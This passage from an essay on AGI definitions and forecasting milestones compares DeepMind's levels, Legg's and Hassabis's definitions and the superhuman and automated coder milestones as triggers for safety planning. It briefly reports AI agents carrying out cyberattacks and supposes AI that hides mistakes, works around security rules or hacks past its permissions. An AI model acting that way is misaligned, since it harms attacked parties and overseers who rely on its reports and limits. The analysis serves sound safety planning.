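In his newsletter Import AI (2023), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark hoped that people who needed to define AGI in policy could now just point to the grid and move on, since human performance is measurable. But somebody still has to do the measuring. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says the grid has no set procedure for revising its levels or choosing tests, so those decisions stay tied to the laboratory that wrote it.

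DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with a framework by Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, that divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition combine several of the others.

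Examiners would test a system on a range of tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions. They would then calculate the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty. The result would be a profile of ten scores rather than a single level.

This answers several of the questions that made Astra hard to rate. The tasks should be private, so that a model can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent third party should check the tasks and the results. People should have the same tools as the AI. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This group is much easier to beat at specialised work than the "skilled adults" of 2023, so the 99th percentile doesn't mean the same thing on both scales.

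The framework is also stricter about breadth. Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty clearly lacks the generality of human intelligence. If the guess above is right, Astra's weakness in learning would be enough to disqualify it. They want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions, even about a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties.

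But many of the tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests for other faculties are public, so models may have trained on them. DeepMind launched a competition on the data science site Kaggle to fill the gaps. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it in a post also called *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

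The gaps probably make AI look better than it is. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault and Griffiths (2026) argue that AI improves fastest where training data and tests are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce. If so, a benchmark built from existing tests will mostly test what AI is good at.

### What DeepMind's leaders mean by AGI

People at DeepMind have used "AGI" for several different points on or near the grid. When introducing a paper on AGI safety in April 2025, Google (2025) defined AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", which is close to the Competent level. The paper itself, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), plans for level 4, which it calls "Exceptional AGI" and defines as a system at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues thought it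 plausible that developers would build such a system by 2030.

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes Legg's own scale. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg would count a system as minimal AGI if it passed a test of all the typical tasks and teams of people then found no weak points after searching for months with full access to its workings.

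Minimal AGI requires less skill than the Competent level because its standard is ordinary people rather than skilled ones. But it allows fewer gaps, so a system that proves theorems could fail to qualify because of a single basic weakness.

In December 2025 Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally estimated it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Two months earlier, he had said it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived, according to Constantin's (2026) *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Greg Brockman had claimed that AGI had arrived less than two weeks before Legg's statement.

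Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, has a stricter definition of AGI, which requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed "Einstein Test" is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In October 2026, he expected AGI in two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*.

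The Einstein Test has a clear pass condition but would be hard to run. Existing models have all been trained on text about relativity, so a new one would have to be trained on the much smaller body of text that survives from before 1911. If that model failed, the reason might only be too little training data. The test also requires matching one of the best physicists in history, which is far above the 99th percentile.

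### The levels as triggers

All of the general levels are currently ambiguous, because the comparison group and the meaning of "most" are unsettled and the benchmark doesn't exist. The levels differ more in timing and risk than in how ambiguous they are.

**Emerging** AGI had already arrived by 2023, according to "Levels of AGI", the paper that defined it. A planner could have used its arrival as a trigger to start preparing for misuse of chatbots, but it can't trigger future changes in strategy because it has already happened.

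Whether the leading models have reached **Competent** AGI is in dispute in late 2026. This level would be a useful trigger for a planner who expects slow progress and wants early notice. It failed as a warning of attacks by AI agents, because such attacks had already happened by the summer, when one could still argue that the leading models were Emerging.

**Expert** AGI is the level most closely tied to job losses. A labour ministry might reasonably plan retraining around this level, but employers could replace programmers long before AI reached the 90th percentile in most other work.

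Morris and colleagues link **Virtuoso** AGI to extreme risk, but that level is probably too late a trigger for most responses. A system's general rating depends on its weaker skills, and companies try hardest to automate their own work. So by the time AI beats 99% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks, it has very likely been that good at AI research for some time.

**Superhuman** AGI would be too late a trigger for almost any response. A group of agents could also reach this level together. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay published by the DeepMind Institute, lists better coordination between agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. A percentile rating of a single agent would not measure what ten thousand of them could do together.

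Shah and colleagues don't use the levels as triggers either. They use Level 4 only to define how capable an AI their safety plan has to handle. DeepMind decides when a model needs protection against misuse by testing it for specific dangerous abilities, under a policy called the Frontier Safety Framework. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends the same approach for governments and singles out advanced cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

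The narrow half of the grid could help here. A planner could ignore the general level and ask when AI becomes Expert at breaking into computer networks. That needs one set of tasks and one comparison group, and nobody has to define "most". Morris and colleagues made a similar proposal, to add test items matched to the danger levels in Anthropic's safety policy. But a percentile doesn't measure harm. A model at the 60th percentile of security professionals may do more damage than a human at the 99th if it costs a few dollars to run and works on a thousand targets at once.

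### A ladder or a single bar

A scale with several levels should give earlier warning than a single threshold, since AI reaches the lower levels first. Suppose, with invented dates, that AI becomes Competent in January 2028, Expert in January 2029 and Virtuoso in July 2029, and that the danger arrives with Virtuoso. An organisation that needs ten months to recognise a milestone and respond would be ready eight months before the danger if its trigger were Competent, but four months too late if its trigger were Expert.

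But an organisation with a single threshold at Competent would have been ready on the same day, so the low threshold helped and the other levels added nothing. Having several levels is more useful to an organisation that plans several responses. It could draft a public statement at Competent, start negotiating access to AI companies soon after, and keep its most expensive step for Expert, when a false alarm is less likely. The time between levels would also show how fast AI is advancing. In the example, the second gap is half as long as the first, which should worry anyone who had planned on another full year.

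The time between levels could shrink much further. Morris and colleagues expect that the ability to learn new skills may speed up progress to the next level. Shah and colleagues assume that AI won't make large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually, but they don't assume that progress will be gradual in calendar time. If AI takes over its own development, it could pass through the levels in order but only weeks apart.

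They therefore try to shorten the time needed to respond by favouring safety measures that fit into the way companies already build AI, so that a company could introduce them quickly at any time. The choice of milestone matters less for planners who can do the same.

Legg's scale leaves more time. If minimal AGI arrived in January 2028, the search for weak points took six months and a response took another nine, the response would be ready in April 2029, almost two years before the earliest date he suggests for full AGI. That would be ample time if the danger begins with full AGI, but the essay that launched the DeepMind Institute, which Legg wrote with Hassabis and James Manyika of Google, lists cyberattacks and biological risks as current concerns.

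Using Hassabis's definition of AGI as the trigger may leave no margin. According to Kanchwala, Hassabis also warned in October 2026 of a serious security incident within roughly two years unless governments and companies raise their standards. By his forecasts, the incident would come before AGI or at about the same time.

### Autonomy as a guide to risk

Morris and colleagues expected that AI would have to reach at least the Virtuoso AGI level before people could let it work fully on its own, but companies did so sooner. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, when no one had shown that the models running them were even Competent across most tasks.

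Autonomy is worth watching because the same model is far less dangerous when it answers questions in a chat window than when it can run programs, use passwords and start copies of itself. Autonomy is also easier to observe than general ability, at least from inside a company. A company can readily check whether an agent can send an email without approval, whereas rating the agent's general ability on DeepMind's scale requires a sample of skilled adults for comparison. A company can also withdraw an agent's permissions within hours, which it can't do with a model's skills.

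Performance matters more than autonomy for some dangers, though. An AI that coaches a novice through making a biological weapon is only a Consultant on the autonomy scale. Limiting it to answering questions would not help, because the danger comes from its answers. Permissions are also a poor guide to the risk from an agent that is good enough at hacking to get around them.

The top of the scale is also a problem, because the definition of a fully autonomous Agent assumes that the AI behaves as its developers intend without constant oversight and knows when to consult a human. An agent that ran unsupervised for a week and attacked another company would not strictly qualify. Safety planners need a category for such an agent, so they would do better to record what a system is allowed to do than whether it can be trusted to do it.

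A workable trigger would probably combine the two measures. For example, an organisation could act when a company first lets a model with Expert hacking skills run for a day without a human approving its actions. Both conditions are fairly easy to check, and together they describe a specific danger. However, outsiders rarely see what permissions companies give their newest models.

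## The superhuman coder and the milestones that replaced it

The superhuman coder (SC) milestone covers only the coding part of AI research, so nobody has to decide what "most" cognitive tasks means. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates coding in early 2027. Its AI then does more and more of the research on its own successors. About a year later, it is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

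Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, says in *50* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, that the group tried to describe what it thought most likely on the main points and filled in details it knew were improbable. Automated coding is one of the main points because the rest of the story depends on it, so Lifland worked on a separate forecast of when it would happen.

### A company with 1,000 engineers

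As Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define it, a company has a superhuman coder when its AI meets three conditions:

- With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers.
- On average, each agent finishes the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.
- The agents can do such tasks in any of the human researchers' areas of expertise.

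Suppose a company has 1,000 research engineers. It would have to be able to run 30,000 agents on a twentieth of its computing power, and each agent would have to finish in one day a task that takes the company's best engineer 30 days. By simple multiplication, the agents could do as much coding as 900,000 copies of that engineer.

AI research would speed up much less than that, because much of it is waiting for experiments to run. If an engineer spends two hours writing an experiment that then runs for 20 hours, the job takes 22 hours. An agent would write the code in four minutes, but the job would still take just over 20 hours. Agents could run many experiments at once, but the experiments would compete for the same chips. In one illustration, Lifland and Jurkovic assume that a superhuman coder makes AI progress 8.5 times as fast.

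The definition also doesn't require what AI researchers call research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. A company with 30,000 agents and poor taste would run a huge number of well-coded experiments but learn little from them. Lifland and Jurkovic do expect the first superhuman coder to have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading company, though.

Oddly, the definition's bar depends on the company. If the company in the example laid off half its engineers, it would need only 15,000 agents. If it instead doubled its computing power, it could run twice as many agents on 5% of the new total. Either change could make an AI that had narrowly missed the milestone count as a superhuman coder, without any improvement in the AI itself.

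### From the superhuman coder to the automated coder

In December 2025 Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues published a new forecasting model with a different main milestone, the automated coder (AC). The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives this milestone "a weaker efficiency requirement". The company has an automated coder if it could remove all its human coders and still progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The AI may again use 5% of the company's computing power.

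For the company with 1,000 engineers, the AI now has to replace only those 1,000 people, rather than 900,000 copies of the best one. The definition also rules out AI use by the humans in the comparison, which DeepMind's levels leave unspecified.

Lifland nevertheless calls SC only "somewhat stronger" than AC. The gap can be small despite the numbers because the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025 he estimated that getting from AI that codes at human cost and speed to AI that meets SC's requirements for numbers and speed would take about seven months. His 80% range was one to 48 months, so the gap could also be large.

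The forecasters usually describe AC more simply, as a company's preference. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) says a company has reached AC when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

They define two later milestones in a similar way. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also has good research taste. A company that had one would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. Behind each short description is a more exact test:

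| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do | Computing power allowed |
|---|---|---|
| AC | replace a company's human coders, who have no AI | 5% of the company's |
| SAR | everything an AC can do, and choose experiments as well as a staff whose members all match the top researcher | 5% of the company's for coding, 1% for choosing experiments |
| TED-AI | fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources | half of the country's AI computing power for any tenth of those jobs |

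SAR also became easier to reach. The original definition required an AI to match what the company's best researchers could do if they were 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous, while the new one only requires it to match them as they are.

The exact test for TED-AI doesn't quite fit its name. An AI could fully automate a customer support job without being as good as the best support worker, so under a literal reading, an AI might pass the test while falling well short of top experts in many fields.

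### What an outsider could observe

An evaluator with enough access could test the speed criterion directly. They could choose, for example, 20 recent coding projects that would each take the company's best engineer about 60 hours, check whether agents finish them in two hours on average, and work out how many such agents 5% of the company's computing power could run. The main problem is that the best engineer would have to spend 30 working weeks doing the projects for comparison, and no company is likely to agree to that. Outsiders without access can estimate how many engineers and chips a company has, but not how fast its unreleased models do its internal work.

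People can also interpret a precisely worded speed criterion differently. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and other experts carefully defined a threefold acceleration in AI progress and asked people to forecast it, but some participants still seem to have had something else in mind.

The preference criterion is easier to understand and needs no list of tasks, since everything that makes a coder valuable to the company counts. But no company will ever have to choose between its engineers and its AI. It can keep both, and will as long as each is worth the cost. Layoffs are therefore a poor sign of whether AC has been reached. A company might keep its engineers for years after AC because they still add something, or fire half of them long before AC to save money.

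A company could get rough evidence about AC from tool outages and holidays. If hardly anyone gets anything done on a day when its AI tools fail, but work continues almost normally in a week when most of its engineers are on holiday, AC is probably close. The evidence is rough because engineers who lost their tools for good would relearn how to work without them, and because the agents might spend the holiday week on tasks that people had prepared.

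A company's preference also depends on how far it trusts its AI. If an AI coded brilliantly but sometimes hid its mistakes or worked around security rules, a sensible company would refuse to depend on it alone. The AI would therefore not qualify as an automated coder, even though it would be more dangerous than one that did. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thinks it plausible that AI's judgement and alignment, rather than its technical skill, will delay the automated coder milestone.

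In practice, outsiders would therefore have to ask the companies' employees. A safety organisation deciding where to put its staff could phone ten engineers it trusts and act on what they say. A government that wants to impose a pause on a reluctant company would need a criterion it can check, so the speed criterion is the better starting point for a law, despite the expense.

### Forecasting by time horizon and revenue

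The original forecast relied heavily on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. In March 2025, the best model METR had tested had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.5 months. To forecast when a superhuman coder (SC) would arrive, they also needed to know what time horizon it would require.

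Jurkovic's central estimate of the required horizon was 1.5 months of work, and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland set the bar that high for METR's test tasks, but thought six months would be enough on real work. If the doubling time stays constant, the horizon reaches Jurkovic's level after ten doublings, or 45 months, and Lifland's after about 16 doublings, or 73 months. Their disagreement therefore changes the forecast by more than two years, even before allowing for the time it takes to make the AI fast and cheap.

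The shape of the trend matters even more. Lifland and Jurkovic both gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, since going from one-month to two-month tasks may be easier than going from one hour to two. The trend would then reach Jurkovic's level in about 29 months and Lifland's in about 37. After 45 months, the formula gives an infinite horizon. Kokotajlo argues that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so if such an AI is ever built, the trend must reach infinity at some point.

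These assumptions are hard to test. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the one parameter that controls whether doublings get easier could move AC in the December 2025 model from 2028 to 2049. The required horizon is also a judgement. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using by then, that change alone brings AC about six months closer.

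It isn't clear what a horizon of several years would mean. A commenter on a forum copy of the December post, *ai futures timelines and takeoff model dec 2025 update* (2025), asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the same amount of feedback from a manager as that person would get, or with less.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other methods in August, one based on revenue, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They matched the leading AI developer's annual revenue to a general index of AI ability and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it reached AC. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and how much computing power the company sets aside for customers. A company that kept its best coding model for its own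 use would earn nothing from it directly.

### Forecasting by uplift

The forecasters gave the most weight to their other new method, which uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the part due to AI is the uplift minus one. The simplest version of the method assumes that this part keeps doubling at a constant rate:

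*months until AC = doubling time × log₂ [(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]*

Kokotajlo's central estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x at AC. The part due to AI then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months:

| Date | Uplift minus one | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 1 | 2x |
| January 2027 | 2 | 3x |
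| June 2027 | 4 | 5x |
| November 2027 | 8 | 9x |
| April 2028 | 16 | 17x |
| May 2028 | 19 | 20x |

The milestone only requires AI to match human engineers working without it, but it has to match them on all of their coding work, including the tasks AI does worst. By the time it can, it will probably be extremely fast at everything else, which would explain an uplift as high as 20x.

Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a much earlier date. In April 2026, staff reported an average uplift of 4x, and the forecasters derived a doubling time of about 3.5 months from the surveys. The part due to AI then has to grow only from 3 to 19, which takes 2.66 doublings, or about nine months. Counting from August gives May 2027, a year earlier than the date from Kokotajlo's inputs. But the 4x figure dates from April, and counting from then gives January 2027.

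The surveys are weak evidence. The earlier one, from September 2025, found a median of 1.25x among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one used a different kind of average. At face value, the part due to AI grew twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the model in the later survey was unusually good for its date.

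Staff also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR found in an earlier study. If this bias stays the same over time, it matters less than one might expect, because it doesn't change the doubling time. For example, if staff overstated the part due to AI threefold in both surveys, the true uplift in April would be 2x instead of 4x, and AC would be about 15 months away.

Another METR study put uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. If uplift starts at 1.04x and his other two inputs stay the same, AC is more than 44 months away. His uncertainty about the final threshold affects the estimate much less. If AC requires 32x, as the forecasters' full model suggests, the estimate rises from 21 months to 25. This low sensitivity to the threshold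 is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where the forecasters disagreed about the threshold by a factor of 80.

In the April 2025 forecast, the formula for the speed-up of AI research should have given 1.87x halfway between 1.1x and 8.5x, but the code failed to subtract one and gave 3.06x. Lifland and Jurkovic later reported that this mistake had moved the forecast date for SC by about nine months.

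In August, Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him similar dates. He chose the inputs for all three, so they aren't independent confirmations. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have leaned towards what they already believed, although they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland and Halstead used the same evidence and put AC one to two years later than Kokotajlo did.

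By November the forecasters were focusing on SAR, mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. When they projected the recent growth in AI's research taste forward, they got SAR in July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. They got mid-2028 from staff reports of uplift across all research work, and late 2027 from data on how many of its research tasks Anthropic had automated.

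### From a good test score to a working coder

The April 2025 forecast's second method started from RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research tasks such as making code run faster on a chip. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, and then how much longer it would take to reach SC. Using this method, Jurkovic expected SC in 2028, Lifland in 2030, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the project, in 2033.

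Schwarz, writing for FutureSearch, accepts the forecast for the test itself. His objection is that an AI with a top score may still be far from a superhuman coder at a real company. RE-Bench tasks take a skilled person about eight hours and about 500 lines of code, and a program scores the result. The forecasters listed what would still be missing and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress:

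| Gap | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no automatic tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| A company's own specialised projects | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Numbers and speed required for SC | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

These central estimates add up to about 43 months for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch was more optimistic than Lifland about long tasks, but more pessimistic about large, messy projects where nobody can quickly tell whether the work is good.

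Schwarz calls the lack of feedback the biggest point of disagreement. Developers train AI with automatic tests or with ratings from people or other models. For projects that take a person six months, he finds it hard to imagine developing a capable AI in much less than six months, because researchers would need about that long to produce training examples or check the results. He also expects AI to get cheaper more slowly than the other forecasters do, and thinks it may be hard to divide work among thousands of agents and combine the results.

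Evidence from 2026 supports his point about feedback. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, it is a third to a half as long as on METR's. So an AI that can complete a huge project with clear tests may still fail at ordinary work that would take a person a day.

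His six-month argument is weaker because he assumes that an AI must practise on six-month projects to be able to do them. People run long projects after learning mostly from shorter ones, and AI may do the same. Redwood Research also found that the gap between internal tasks and METR's did not seem to be growing quickly.

FutureSearch's date of 2033 now looks late, but it included about a year for delays from wars, government intervention and companies that stumble or have other priorities. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as technically possible, so the two groups' dates aren't directly comparable.

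### How the scenario has held up

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in February that progress was running at about 65% of the pace their scenario had predicted. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and in August the group gave a range of 70–90%.

The average covers very different results:

- **Revenue** was slightly ahead. OpenAI reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, compared with a prediction of $18 billion.
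- **Bug fixing** was well behind. On SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software problems, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- **Time horizons** were on pace with the forecast model's central path, but at 66% of the pace of the curve that the writers had published, which contained an error.
- **Uplift in AI research** was behind, mostly because the writers had overestimated it at the start. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025.

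The grades are fairly good for a scenario with so many details that could have been wrong. The early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", was largely right, while the mid-2026 chapter, in which China merges its AI projects and makes a national effort to catch up, was mostly wrong. The writers graded their own work, which gave them some room to choose. In February, counting every prediction equally would have raised the average from 65% to 75%. The writers reported both figures and preferred the lower one.

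Uplift is the most relevant of these measures for someone watching for SC or AC, and until autumn 2026 it was the one that made the scenario look too fast. The forecasters then concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had used the average pace to predict AC in mid-2027, or early 2028 if the true pace was nearer 60%. That prediction depends on a single average describing measures that were moving at very different speeds.

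### The coding milestones as triggers

None of these milestones comes with a procedure for deciding whether AI has reached it. Metaculus has both written rules and a panel for disputes, while the AI Futures Project publishes forecasts and revises its definitions when it finds better ones. Revising definitions is good practice for forecasters, but an organisation that had promised in 2025 to act on SC would have had to decide for itself whether to switch to AC when the forecasters did.

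It could instead set its trigger at a level of uplift measured by an independent evaluator such as METR. Under the simple model, the time from 5x to 20x depends only on the doubling time, so planners who disagree about today's uplift can still agree on how much warning they would get. The warning is about 11 months if uplift doubles every five months, and about eight months if it doubles every 3.5. A response that takes ten months, including the delay in recognising the milestone, would be a month early with the slower doubling and two months late with the faster one.

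A trigger at 3x would leave enough time in both cases, with about 16 months of warning in one and a little over 11 in the other. But uplift is hard to measure. According to Anthropic's staff survey, AI had passed 3x before the end of April 2026, while Kokotajlo's estimate was that it would do so in January 2027. An organisation that chose this trigger would have to name the study that counts, or its staff would spend those months arguing about whether AI had reached 3x.

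Even AC would be too late a trigger for responding to some dangers. AI agents had already carried out cyberattacks in the summer of 2026, when Kokotajlo estimated uplift at only 2x. The coding milestones are better warnings of AI that takes over developing its own successors.

These milestones are more closely tied to that danger than any definition of AGI. SAR closely matches Karnofsky's tripwire for AI that can do the work of a top company's main research teams, and SC and AC cover a large part of what such AI would need. The forecasters think that companies are not on track to align a SAR, and that a misaligned one that built its own successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. They therefore want a pause or a substantial slowdown before anyone builds a SAR. A planner who agrees should treat SAR as the danger and set the trigger at AC or earlier.

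Some people doubt that SAR would soon lead to TED-AI. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that evidence of faster AI research doesn't show whether it would. People who expect slow progress often argue that AI will need data from other fields, which may take a long time to collect however good the AI researchers are. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but hasn't made up his mind. A planner worried about humans losing control of AI research can act on uplift without settling the question, but someone preparing for mass unemployment can't, because the timing of job losses depends on how quickly AI masters work outside AI research.

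## Uneven abilities and definitions that require every task

AI masters different kinds of work at very different times, so it is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. People in the field call this jaggedness. It causes trouble for anyone whose trigger is an all-tasks definition, which AI meets only by reaching the bar on every task, or virtually every task, in a broad set. TED-AI and Legg's minimal AGI are all-tasks definitions. So is ARC Prize's definition, a system that can acquire "any skill a human can" as efficiently as a human can.

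### Theorems, video games and weddings

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Alpöge guided the search but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

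Six months earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 had become the first Claude model to finish Pokémon Red, a video game for children. It needed about 112,000 steps over several months. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gives these figures in Planned Obsolescence (2026), in an August review of ten predictions she had made in January. For each of five kinds of task, she had picked an easier one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. By 13 August the results were very uneven:

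| Kind of task | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | a paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a typical ten-year-old: done | Slay the Spire 2, as well as a top player with 50 hours of practice: not yet |
| Designing games | a simple choose-your-own-adventure game: probably done | a very good ten-hour text adventure: clearly not |
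| Video | a coherent four-minute film: close | a short film good enough for a festival: not yet |
| Logistics | a birthday party for about 20 guests: unclear | a wedding with 100 guests: clearly not |

Most parents can organise a birthday party, though hardly any could solve the hardest Olympiad problem. Cotra thinks AI agents might manage the party if someone set them up carefully enough. She is much more confident that they can't yet organise a wedding, because many people would pay for that service and she would have heard of it. She expects the agents' weak reliability and judgement to cause serious problems in a project of that size.

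AI's abilities are uneven even within mathematics. Several people told Cotra that AI agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper on their own. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof and got more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

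Some of the contrast comes from comparing different systems. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. But single models are uneven too. The same page lists Astra at 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard maths problems, and at 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Scores on different tests aren't directly comparable, so the gap only suggests unevenness. Cotra's table may even understate the unevenness, because she chose her tasks partly for being easy to specify, and she notes that such tasks favour AI.

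### The slowest ability sets the date

AI meets an all-tasks definition on the day it masters the slowest ability on the list. A danger becomes possible on the day AI has the last of the abilities that the danger needs:

*date of an all-tasks milestone = latest date among all abilities on the list*

*date of a danger = latest date among the abilities it needs*

If an AGI definition requires every ability that a danger depends on, the danger becomes possible no later than the milestone. It becomes possible earlier unless it depends on the last of the required abilities that AI acquires.

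In this example with invented dates, AI reaches the required level at mathematics in January 2027, coding in July 2027, finding security holes in January 2028, spatial reasoning in January 2029 and long-term memory in January 2031. A planner worries about two dangers. An attack on a power grid requires coding and finding security holes, so it becomes possible in January 2028. A year-long fraud in which an AI keeps track of what it has told hundreds of victims requires coding and long-term memory, so it becomes possible in January 2031.

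The planner could use any of three rules. A rule based on the average might require 80%, or four of the five abilities. Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage similarly listed ten tasks and said that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality.

| Rule | Date met | For the grid attack | For the year-long fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ability | January 2031 | three years late | same day |
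| Average of 80% | January 2029 | one year late | two years early |
| Only what the danger needs | January 2028 for the attack, January 2031 for the fraud | same day | same day |

The every-ability rule is useless for the grid attack. The average rule works well for the fraud only by luck, because its timing depends on spatial reasoning, which has nothing to do with fraud. If AI had mastered spatial reasoning in 2033 instead, the average would have reached 80% in January 2031, on the day the fraud became possible.

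The rule based on the abilities each danger requires gives no warning by itself, since it is met when the danger arrives. But planners can use it to decide which abilities to track. For instance, they could act when AI finds security holes half as well as the attack requires, to leave enough time to respond.

The longer the list of required abilities, the later AI will meet the definition. If AI has a 90% chance of mastering each ability by 2030, and the abilities are independent, its chance of mastering all of them is 73% for a list of three, 35% for ten and about 0.5% for fifty. Real abilities tend to improve together, so the actual chance falls more slowly as the list grows.

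Changing "every" to "virtually every" lets AI meet a definition sooner when only a few unrelated tasks lag behind. The exact test for TED-AI, for example, ignores the 5% of remote jobs where AI lags most. That allowance would hardly change the date if a third of remote jobs depended on one missing ability, such as long-term memory.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks and others, is the most detailed attempt to score AI on the whole range of human thinking. It defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The score covers ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, and excludes physical skills. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on more than a century of psychological testing.

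| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

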